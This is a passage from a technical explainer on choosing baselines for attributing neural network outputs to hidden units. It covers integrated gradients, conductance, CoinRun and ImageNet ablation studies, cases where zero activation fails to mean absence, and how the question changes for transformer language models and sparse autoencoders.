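For the black object on a white background, (h, g) = (0.8, 0) and R = 1.2. When we scale the activations by α, the sum inside the ReLU is 1.6α − 0.4, so R stays at 0 until α reaches 0.25. The slope of R with respect to h is 0 over the first quarter of the line and 2 over the rest, which averages 1.5. The score of h is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the score of g is 0. With only ten steps, the slope is 2 at eight of the ten points, so the score of h is 1.28, slightly above the exact value of 1.2.

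### Gradient times activation

Gradient times input, applied to the hidden layer, takes less computation because it uses a single step, at α = 1. It gives h a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is higher than R = 1.2 because the gradient at α = 1 doesn't reflect the first quarter of the line, where h had no effect.

The method can also give too little credit, as gradient times input did for the saturating function. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, cite both kinds of error as reasons to follow a whole path. These errors are real, although each of the paper's two numerical examples contains a slip: one has a maximum where saturation requires a minimum, and the other has an input just below a threshold instead of just above it.

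The two methods give identical scores when G consists of weighted sums and ReLUs without biases. Multiplying all the activations by α then multiplies every later sum by α, so no sum changes sign. The same units stay on from just above zero to the actual activations, and the gradient is constant along the line. G(0) is also 0, so the scores add up to the full output. If we drop the −0.4 from R, for example, both methods give h a score of 1.6.

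Only the biases after the chosen layer matter here, because A(x) is fixed before the calculation starts. Using a softmax output, which converts logits into probabilities, also breaks the agreement, even in a network without biases.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, is closely related. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes it, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel of the last convolutional layer, multiplies the channel's activations by that average and adds up the channels. (A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces.) A channel whose activations are all zero contributes nothing, so zero activation is the implied baseline, though users never have to choose it. Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero, which hides evidence against the class.

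### Conductance starts from an image

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a different way to score hidden units, which they call conductance. It begins with ordinary integrated gradients on the pixels and measures how much of the attribution flows through each unit:

Condⱼ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂aⱼ × ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ] dα

Here ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ is the effect of pixel i on unit j, and ∂F/∂aⱼ is the effect of unit j on the output. Both are measured at the blended image x′ + α(x − x′).

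In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) rewrote this formula in a way that makes its baseline visible. As α increases, pixel i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If we multiply that rate by the pixel's effect on unit j and add up over all pixels, the chain rule gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes. So

Condⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂aⱼ × daⱼ/dα] dα

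This path through the hidden layer's activations ends at A(x), like the path from zero, but starts at A(x′), the layer's response to the baseline image. The total is F(x) − F(x′).

A(x′) is usually not zero, even when x′ is zero. When all the pixels are zero, the weighted sum in each first-layer unit is just its bias, so every unit with a positive bias is active. Later layers receive these activations and add their own biases.

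In the original two-pixel network, the biases of h and g are negative, so both units output 0 on a black image and the two starting points are the same. They differ in the rewritten version from the previous section, where F = 2k + 2l − g − 2.4, because a black image gives k = 1, l = 0.2 and g = 0. The black object on a white background gives k = 2, l = 0 and g = 0.

| Starting point | k | l | g | Total |
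|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Activations on a black image | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Conductance scores k only on its rise from 1 to 2. It gives l a negative score, even though l is inactive for this picture, because l was active on the black image and its drop to zero lowered the output.

"Attribution to hidden neurons" can therefore refer to a comparison with a layer whose activations are all zero or with the layer's response to a baseline image. Conductance uses a baseline image, so its users still have to choose one and deal with all the difficulties of black, blurred and random images.

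The paths also differ in shape. On a straight path from zero, all activations grow in proportion. Under conductance, each activation is determined by the blended images, and in deeper layers it may rise and then fall, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. A unit that is inactive at both ends of the path can therefore receive a nonzero conductance if it was active in between and its effect on the output changed along the way. On a straight path from zero, such a unit always scores 0.

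Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute, which limited their main experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues' version needs only standard gradients. At each step, it multiplies a unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, then adds up the products. Shrikumar and colleagues named this method "Neuron Integrated Gradients", which is easy to confuse with integrated gradients from zero activation. Conductance is still in use. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026), for instance, applies it to networks that process images and text together.

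### A network that plays CoinRun

In 2020, researchers used the zero-activation version to study a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. Software generates each new level, with buzzsaws, moving enemies and other hazards. The network receives one small image of the game at a time and outputs its next action and a value estimate, which is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it will take.

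The researchers explained the value estimate using the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found the features easiest to interpret. They computed gradients at ten points on a straight path from zero to the actual activations. They noted that any set of activations could in theory serve as the starting point, but chose zero because it tends to work well in practice and because G(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate.

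That is a claim about neutrality and doesn't depend on what an inactive neuron represents. By Hentschel's definition, zero activation would be neutral if G(0) equaled the average value. But "of the same order" is a much looser match. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 are of the same order, but a reader would interpret an attribution total very differently depending on which one it was measured from.

The scores were concentrated in a few combinations of channel and position. In one example, ten of these accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The researchers then grouped the channels into a handful of features and labelled each by looking at the game images that activated it most. The features included buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

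Some of the scores were puzzling, such as those of a buzzsaw feature that had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The researchers suspected that correlation between features was the cause. For example, if a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, and the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be the same, but in the second case the wall would have a negative attribution, as if it were a bad sign.

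A feature could also be active when its object was absent. At one point the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The attribution was still useful because it revealed this mistake.

To test the features, the researchers edited the network so that one of them no longer affected the next layer. Each feature nearly coincided with a single channel, so the edit had almost the same effect as setting that channel's activation to zero. They then ran the original and edited networks on 10,000 levels each and recorded the cause of each failure.

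| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. The second edit was less precise. Failures from enemies moving right also rose about eightfold, possibly because enemies can change direction.

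Neither edit removed a skill completely. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had another way to detect them.

The results are good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest. They don't show that zero was the best baseline, because the researchers didn't repeat the procedure with features found using a different baseline. A channel this important to the network might well have stood out with several baselines.

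### Silencing filters in an image classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores on an early Inception network with 5,484 filters. They scored each filter by adding up its scores at all positions, then checked the scores by ablation. For each of 100 photographs, they silenced the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated this for the other measures.

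They silenced a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity. The weighted sum is then negative for any input, so the ReLU outputs 0 at every position. They also ran the comparison on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the effect of silencing.

| Measure | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
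| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation alone did badly partly because a ReLU's output is never negative, so it can't indicate whether a filter raises or lowers the score. Internal influence, an earlier method, averages a unit's gradient along the path of images but ignores how much the unit's activation changes. This omission can reverse the sign of the result.

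Gradient times activation came first on both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it. Silencing one filter among thousands leaves the rest of the network close to its normal state, where the ordinary gradient predicts the effect well. This can penalise a method that follows a path. Suppose the output is ReLU(p + q − 1) and both units are at 1, which makes the output 1. Silencing either unit lowers the output by 1, and gradient times activation also gives each unit 1. Integrated gradients from zero gives each unit ½, because the output stays at 0 over the first half of the path. The integrated gradients scores add up to the actual output, whereas the effects of silencing add up to 2. Both sets of scores are valid, but the test rewards only the scores that match the effects of silencing.

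Part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.79 may have a second cause, which the paper doesn't discuss. Silencing a filter and gradient times activation both compare the filter's activation with zero, while conductance compares it with the filter's activation on the baseline image. The experiment can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the path.

Even so, the filters with high conductance affected the predictions. When Dhamdhere and colleagues silenced these filters, it took an average of 3.7 to change the prediction, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence instead changed the prediction for only 5 photographs.

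Conductance did best on a different test that involved no silencing. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five classes, such as five kinds of boat, and used each measure to pick the filters that mattered most for those classes. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of those filters alone. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation alone. With 20 filters, conductance and gradient times activation were much closer, at 88% and 84%. A measure does well on this test by picking filters that distinguish the classes, which may not be the filters that contributed most to a particular prediction.

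Neither test included integrated gradients from zero activation. Conductance and gradient times activation differ in both baseline and path, so we can't tell from the results which baseline is better.

Shrikumar and colleagues removed the mismatch by setting units to their activations on a black image instead of to zero. They did this for 10% of a layer at once, on a network for handwritten digits, and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' scores. Conductance, which follows the whole path, had an average error of 457.9 in the first convolutional layer and 255.5 in the second. A single gradient, multiplied by each unit's difference from its activation on the black image, did just as well, with errors of 457.3 and 255.3. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because a single gradient still fails when a network saturates.

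### Later tests on vision networks

Later work has applied similar scores to larger networks. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the units of ResNet-152 by average conductance, using a black image as the baseline, and then set the units to zero in order of rank. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than removing units in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, which they attribute to importance being spread evenly across that layer.

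They set units to zero because they took a ReLU's zero to mean that no feature is present. The experiment therefore used two baselines, each unit's response to a black image for the ranking and zero activation for the removal. The ranking still worked, at least in the convolutional layer, so the mismatch can't have drastically changed the order of the units.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used zero activation for both. It applied integrated gradients with 50 steps to ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, but attributed a single neuron's activation to the neurons in the previous layer. Repeating this layer by layer produces a map of which neurons feed into which.

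To check the scores, they removed neurons and recorded how much this changed the set of 50 image patches that activated the target neuron most strongly. For single neurons, the correlation between score and change was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation weakened as they removed more neurons at once, up to 50. A high score is therefore better evidence of what a neuron does by itself than of what a large group does jointly.

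Cao and colleagues also tested whether the top-scoring neurons mattered to the network's predictions. Masking them in one of GoogLeNet's last layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had very little effect. They also examined photographs that ResNet50 had misclassified as bees. Many of these activated groups of neurons for pink petals or green backgrounds, and masking either group changed the prediction. Random neurons are an easy control to beat, though, so comparing against them can't distinguish a good baseline from an adequate one.

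*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tests the baseline more directly, using a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the anatomy of real flies. Dhawan scored the model's 604 types of connection between cells rather than the cells themselves, so the results may not carry over exactly to neurons. For each type, he measured how the model's response to moving patterns changed when he removed the signal and when he replaced it with its average over other stimuli.

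Dhawan computed the scores with integrated gradients and with a method that takes less compute and uses a single gradient, much like gradient times activation. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured effects, averaged over ten trained versions of the model. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Each cell has one number for each of two responses.

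| Baseline of the score | Replacement in the test | Single gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.01 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.39 |

Scores with a zero baseline were good at predicting the effects of removing a signal, but almost useless for predicting the effects of replacing it with its average. When Dhawan used the average signal as the baseline instead, most of the agreement between the scores and the effects returned. The single gradient again did better than integrated gradients, probably in part because the test changed one type of connection at a time, while integrated gradients scaled all 604 together.

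The most important connections were easier to find than this suggests. For every combination of baseline and test, a connection that was truly among the top 20 had a better than 90% chance of scoring above one that wasn't. This may be why Lundstrom and colleagues could rank units using one baseline and remove them using another. But even the best-matched score placed only about 13 of the 20 most important connections in its own top 20.

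## When does zero activation fail to mean absence in a rectifier network?

Dhawan's results show how a model responds to zero, but not whether zero stands for something missing from the input. The argument that it does relies on the ReLU's threshold and holds that a unit outputs zero because it didn't detect its pattern. This argument can fail for a whole layer, for units that respond when something is missing, for networks with large biases in later layers, and for units that have no single pattern.

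### A layer that is never silent

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

p = ReLU(x − 0.4)

q = ReLU(0.6 − x)

The unit p is zero when x is at most 0.4, and q is zero when x is at least 0.6. But they are never both zero, because their sum is 0.2 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and larger everywhere else.

Suppose the next layer has a unit r = ReLU(0.2 − p − q), and the output is F = p + 5r. Since p + q is never below 0.2, r is zero for every input, and F is simply p. At zero activation (p = q = 0), however, r is 0.2 and F is 1. For x = 1, p is 0.6, q is 0, and F is 0.6, so integrated gradients from zero gives p a score of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The negative score implies that p lowers the output, although for real inputs the output rises whenever p does. The error comes from r, which no input activates. Training can't correct r's weight of 5, because r is zero on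 every training example.

Larger layers also leave most combinations of active and silent units unused. With a single input x, each unit in the first layer switches at most once as x increases, so 100 units can produce at most 101 of their 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves upper limits on the average number of these patterns for networks with more inputs and random weights. The limits don't establish whether the all-silent pattern occurs, but we can't assume that it does.

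If all the units in a layer are inactive for every input, the network is broken. The layer passes on the same values each time, so the output never changes and there is nothing to attribute. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports 30 training runs of a network with 16 hidden units on a two-class version of MNIST. The network fitted the data in 23 runs and ended with all hidden units inactive in the other seven.

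Silencing one unit leaves the others at the values the picture produced, whereas integrated gradients from zero starts with the whole layer silent. The CoinRun edits removed one feature at a time, so they don't show that a silent layer is a sensible starting point. Silencing one unit can also produce an impossible state. At x = 0.5, p and q are both 0.1. Silencing p leaves q at 0.1, but no input gives q = 0.1 with p = 0.

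For small networks, software can prove which states are possible. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes each ReLU with linear constraints and a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A solver then determines whether any valid input turns a given unit on or off. We could use the same constraints to check whether any valid input turns off a whole layer. No valid input turns off both p and q, because x can't be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6.

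Serra and colleagues concede that their method can't handle very large networks. For those, we can run many real inputs and record the layer's lowest total activation. A minimum far above zero shows that the layer's activations are rarely, if ever, all zero in ordinary use, though an all-zero layer may still be possible.

Using the layer's mean activations as the baseline avoids part of the problem. If a unit in the next layer never receives a positive sum from real inputs, its sum isn't positive at the mean either, or anywhere on the straight line from the mean to a real state, so unit r stays off. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, p and q both average 0.18, and p gets a more sensible score of 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 for x = 1. But no input produces (0.18, 0.18), and the guarantee that such units stay off covers only the next layer.

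The activations on a reference image are a safer starting point because at least one input produces them. The straight line from there also keeps r off, though the states along it may still be impossible. If we only want to know about one unit in a wide layer, setting that unit alone to zero usually avoids the worst of the problem.

### Units that respond to something missing

We can add a third unit to the two-pixel network. (It is unrelated to the k in the rewritten version.)

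k = ReLU(0.5 − x₁ − x₂)

F = 2h − g − k

The bias of 0.5 switches k on, and light switches it off, so k is active only when the picture is dark overall. On a black picture, h and g are 0, k is 0.5 and F is −0.5. On the black object on a white background, (0, 1), h is 0.8, g and k are 0, and F is 1.6.

The table shows the scores for (0, 1) from three starting points. The mean activations are averages over random values of both brightnesses between 0 and 1.

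| Starting point | h | g | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero activation | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Activations on a black image | 1.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Mean activations | 1.43 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.54 |

With zero activation as the baseline, k gets no credit because it is inactive. With its activation on a black image as the baseline, it gets 0.5, because the white background switched it off and so removed a penalty. Conductance with a black-image baseline also gives 0.5 because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues note, when the output is a weighted sum of the units, a unit's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation.

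Zero activation is the right baseline for finding which active units produced the score, and the black image is right for finding why this picture scores higher than a dark one. But we can't read k = 0 as a sign that something is missing from the picture, because it means that enough light is present.

Units that respond to missing patterns seem to be common. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs an inhibiting connection and something else to switch the neuron on, such as another pattern or, as in k, a bias.

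To test for such neurons, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the channel least. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with the least activating ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively.

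The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. By the same definition, h encodes the absence of a bright object, because brightening the object lowers h. Many channels appear to work like h, combining a pattern that must be present with one that must be missing. One ResNet-50 channel, for example, responds to features of Border collies and is inhibited by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The counts therefore don't mean that nearly every unit is active on an empty image.

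Such combinations make zero ambiguous. For a white object on a white background, h is zero because the bright object cancels the bright background. Hesse and colleagues point out that after a ReLU, an inhibited unit looks the same as one that detected nothing. Zero still means that h did not detect its pattern, "bright background and no bright object", but it doesn't show which half was missing.

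The effect of this inhibition on predictions is harder to determine. For each image, Hesse and colleagues chose the channel that mattered most to the prediction and pasted in eight patches that inhibited it. This changed 84% of predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches may also have contained evidence for other classes. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the inhibiting patches changed 8.2% of predictions and the random patches changed 3.5%. Most of the original effect therefore probably came from patterns that the patches added, though inhibition still had some effect.

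We can also keep the zero baseline and explain the same output on a different picture. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a picture contained a green pixel. For a picture without one, integrated gradients from a zero input attributed the "no green pixel" output to the red and blue pixels, although these were equally common in both classes. When they explained the same output on a picture with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative attribution, which showed that the output depended on it. Similarly, in the two-pixel network, k gets a score of −0.5 from zero activation on the black picture.

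Missing an inhibitor can leave a network relying on a shortcut. In another experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training data had a colourful patch beside it, and no malignant one did. Penalising the patch's attribution for the "benign" output didn't remove the shortcut. The network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, because it treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Penalising that attribution as well raised the figure to 43%.

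Mean activations help little with a unit like k. It is active for only an eighth of random pictures, so its mean is close to zero and its score is only 0.02. A reference image in which k is active works much better, but choosing one requires knowing what activates k.

### An output that is far from neutral

Attribution scores measured from a zero-activation baseline sum to F(x) − G(0), where G(0) is the network's output when every activation in the layer is zero. Biases in the later layers can give G(0) almost any value.

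Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the biases of its output layer are 2 and 0. If the last hidden layer is silent, these biases are the logits, and the first class gets a probability of

e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 88%

When the network gives a picture a 95% probability of belonging to the first class, the units' scores add up to only 7 percentage points. When it gives a picture a 60% probability, they add up to −28 points, so the units appear to be evidence against the class that the network predicts. If 10% of the training examples belonged to that class, the neutral prediction in Hentschel's sense would be 10%, and the second picture's probability would be 50 points above it.

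If there are several layers above the silent one, we can't read G(0) from a single set of biases. The first layer's biases may activate some of its units, whose outputs then combine with the biases of the next layer. In the example with p and q, this makes G(0) equal to 1, although no real input produces an output above 0.6.

The check requires only one extra run of the later layers:

1. Replace all activations in the chosen layer with zeros and compute the output.
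2. Compare it with the average output and the range of outputs over a sample of real inputs. For a classifier, do this for every class, because a score near zero for one class can go with a score near 100% for another.
3. Report G(0) alongside the attributions, so that readers can see what the total is measured from.

Using the mean activations as the baseline solves the problem only when the layer feeds directly into the logits. The logit at the mean activations is then exactly the average logit, because weighted sums preserve averages. This does not hold for probabilities or when there are more ReLUs in between, so in those cases the output at the mean needs the same check.

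A reference image gives us more control because we can choose one with a neutral output. If we don't need to explain the whole prediction, we can also measure something that doesn't involve G(0), such as how much the output changes when we silence one unit. To explain why one picture scores higher than another, we can subtract their attributions. The attributions sum to F(x) − G(0) and F(y) − G(0), so G(0) cancels and the differences sum to F(x) − F(y). But the scores of individual units may still depend on unrealistic states near zero.

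### Units without a single pattern

Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(a + b), where a measures how strongly a picture shows a dog's ear and b does the same for a car wheel. If a is 2 and b is 3, the unit outputs 5. It outputs 0 for a picture with neither, so zero is a reasonable baseline for the two patterns together. But to measure what the ear contributed, we should compare 5 with 3, the activation without the ear. That baseline depends on how strongly the picture shows a wheel, so no fixed activation of this unit can represent the absence of an ear.

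Hesse and colleagues found mixed responses of this kind among the patterns that inhibit a unit. For two ResNet-50 channels, the eight least activating patches showed several different concepts. They picked three related patches for each channel to make their main illustration easier to interpret, and warn that this choice may make the channels look more specialised than they are.

The unit's mean activation can't separate the patterns either, because it averages over pictures with ears, wheels, both or neither. A reference image can separate them if it is the same picture without the ear, but making that image again raises the question of what to put in the ear's place. Scoring separate ear and wheel detectors in an earlier layer may be easier, if the network has them.

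Another option is to look for a combination of units that tracks only one pattern. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition to such combinations, calculating each one as a weighted sum of the layer's values before the ReLU. But a weighted sum can be negative, so zero isn't a threshold for it as it is for a rectified unit, and the usual argument for a zero baseline doesn't apply.

A unit that is always active has the opposite problem, because it never outputs the zero that would indicate absence. For example, c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) lies between 1 and 3 for every picture. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a ReLU acts as a linear element on a sample where it is always active. The threshold, which was the reason for treating zero as absence, then has no effect.

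Suppose the score includes the term 0.5c. For the picture (0, 1), c is 2, so its attribution is 1 when the baseline is zero activation. But 2 is also the average value of c over random pictures, so c contributes nothing unusual here, and its attribution is 0 when the baseline is that average. When the baseline is c's activation on a black image, which is 1, its attribution is 0.5.

Attributions to such units can also depend on redundant parts of the network. Serra and colleagues show that we can sometimes remove an always-active unit without changing any output by adjusting the next layer's weights and biases. Suppose a second unit, d = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3), adds 0.25d to the score. Since d always equals 2c + 1, we can replace 0.5c + 0.25d with c + 0.25. With zero activation as the baseline, the attributions for the picture (0, 1) add up to 2.25 before the replacement and 2 after it. With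 mean activations as the baseline, they add up to 0 in both cases.

It isn't clear how common these units are. In small, fully connected networks, Serra and colleagues found that on average 32% of units never switched between on and off across the MNIST training images. The figures were 41% for CIFAR-10 and 42% for CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. But these figures combine units that were always on with units that were always off. Most of the networks were also trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes units that never switch more common. About 1% of the units that never changed state across the training images did change state on the test images, so "always" applies only to the data tested.

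Mean activations suit a unit like c but not a detector like h. Since completeness holds for any starting point, we can use zero for the detectors and the mean for units that are always active. For h, g and c, that gives the state (0, 0, 2), which a uniform mid-grey picture produces. A larger network may have no input that produces the mixed state, so we would have to check the network's output for that state and how close the state is to those that real inputs produce.

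## Does zero activation still work in language models?

The defence of zero activation relied on the threshold of a rectified unit, but most current language models have no rectified units. They are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and build a list of numbers for each token, layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks, small networks with one hidden layer of neurons, process each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total of component outputs at each position.

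### Smooth neurons

GPT-2 and many other language models replace the ReLU with a smooth function, usually GELU or SiLU:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here z is the neuron's weighted sum, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Φ(z) and σ(z) both rise from 0 to 1 as z increases, so the output is close to z when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. In between, the output falls to a minimum of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

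| Weighted sum z | ReLU(z) | SiLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −0.015 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.278 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.090 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 |

Zero is no longer a neuron's lowest output, and only one value of the weighted sum produces exactly zero. The slope at that value is ½, so the neuron is still sensitive to its input. When the feature it detects is absent, the neuron usually outputs a small negative number.

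Using SiLU in the two-pixel network shows the effect. For the black object on a white background, h = SiLU(0.8) = 0.55 and g = SiLU(−1.2) = −0.28, so F = 2h − g = 1.38. With a baseline of zero activation, h gets 1.10 of the credit and g gets 0.28. A fifth of the credit therefore goes to the unit for the opposite pattern, which got none when the units were rectified. No picture can bring both units to zero, because the background would have to be both 0.2 brighter and 0.2 darker than the object.

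An error of 0.28 hardly matters for a single neuron with a large activation, but a layer can have more than ten thousand neurons, most of them near their resting values, so the errors can add up. Smooth neurons also lack the rescaling property that favoured zero over other constants. For example, at z = −1, SiLU(10z) is almost 0, while 10 × SiLU(z) is −2.7.

### Gated neurons

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input after passing one of them through a smooth function:

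activation = SiLU(u) × v

The first factor acts as a gate. When u is very negative, the activation is close to 0 whatever v is. When u is 2, the activation is 1.76 if v is 1 and −1.76 if v is −1.

A gated neuron multiplies its gate by a linear function of the input, v, so it can output zero because the gate is shut or because v happens to be zero. Only a shut gate resembles a rectified unit that has detected nothing. Flipping the signs of all the weights in v and of the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the model unchanged, so zero is only a midpoint for v, as it is for a tanh unit.

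Trained neurons respond to inputs with both positive and negative activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes the two separately for each neuron. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

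### Attention heads and the residual stream

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can read. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can't all be zero even when no position is relevant. The output is therefore zero only if the vectors cancel. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", though it uses zero in its main experiments.

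Zero can still be a common value inside an attention head. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, recorded the individual numbers that heads compute just before their final set of weights. Most were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. A minority were centred elsewhere, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. For the symmetric majority, zero is close to the average, but it isn't a threshold below which the head detected nothing.

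The residual stream is an even worse candidate. It begins with the token's own embedding, so setting it to zero deletes the word along with everything the model has worked out about it. Components also normalise the stream before they read it. In Llama models, this means dividing each entry by the stream's typical size:

normalised xᵢ = xᵢ / √(ε + mean of all xⱼ²)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one component writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the stream is (3, 4). The normalised stream is (0.85, 1.13). If we set the first component's output to zero, the normalised stream becomes (0, 1.41), so the second component's contribution grows by a quarter although its output hasn't changed.

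Normalisation also makes integrated gradients fail when the baseline is a zero residual stream. If we multiply the final residual stream by α, the division in normalisation cancels α, so the model's output is the same for almost every α between 0 and 1. The entire change from the output at zero happens in a tiny interval near α = 0. A ten-step calculation would miss this interval and produce attributions that sum to roughly zero.

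### Features with a threshold of their own

Researchers can recover a meaningful zero by training a second network to describe the activations of the first. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give one reason to do so, which is that ordinary neurons are often non-zero, making it hard to tell when one is really responding. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations a at one place in the model and computes

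z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

ã = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns a into a longer list z, often with 32 times as many entries or more. The second line builds ã, a reconstruction of a, from z. Training rewards accurate reconstructions in which few entries of z are active. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The ReLU gives each feature a threshold, which smooth neurons lack. Hanna and colleagues therefore define a feature's weight in an explanation as how much the model's performance would change if the feature were set to 0.

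Some autoencoders use other functions, such as top-k, which keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A feature can then be zero even if it detected its pattern, because other features were stronger.

Setting every feature to zero doesn't produce a vector of zeros. The original activations consist of three parts:

a = b_dec + (contributions of the features) + error

Suppose one entry of a is 5, with 2 from the bias b_dec, 2.5 from the features and 0.5 from the error. If we set all features to zero and keep the error, the entry falls only to 2.5. The features' attributions account only for the change from 2.5 to 5.

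The bias is the same for every text, so it can hold whatever the model nearly always writes at that place, and no feature gets credit for that content. The error differs from text to text and can contain information the autoencoder failed to capture. Hanna and colleagues show errors as separate nodes in their software's graphs and warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of the flow starts from these nodes.

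A feature can also have zero activation when its concept is present in the text. This happens in feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" because another feature already represents that word.

### Replacements for zero

Attribution to neurons, heads and the residual stream still requires a baseline. Much of the research on language models uses ablation, so choosing a baseline usually means choosing which value to substitute for a component's activation.

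*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones on a given task. In the same year, Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin.

| Replacement | Value put in the component's place | Question it answers |
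|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | What does the component add beyond what it writes on average? |
| Resampled | Its value on another input | What happens if the component responds to a different text? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input with one detail changed | How much of the behaviour depends on that detail passing through the component? |
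| Optimal | The constant that minimises loss | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the component? |
| Peak | Its most common value | What happens if the component stays in its usual state? |

These values can differ. For example, if a neuron's activation is 1 on three texts and 5 on a fourth, its mean activation is 2 and its most common activation is 1. An activation resampled from these texts has a 75% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being 5.

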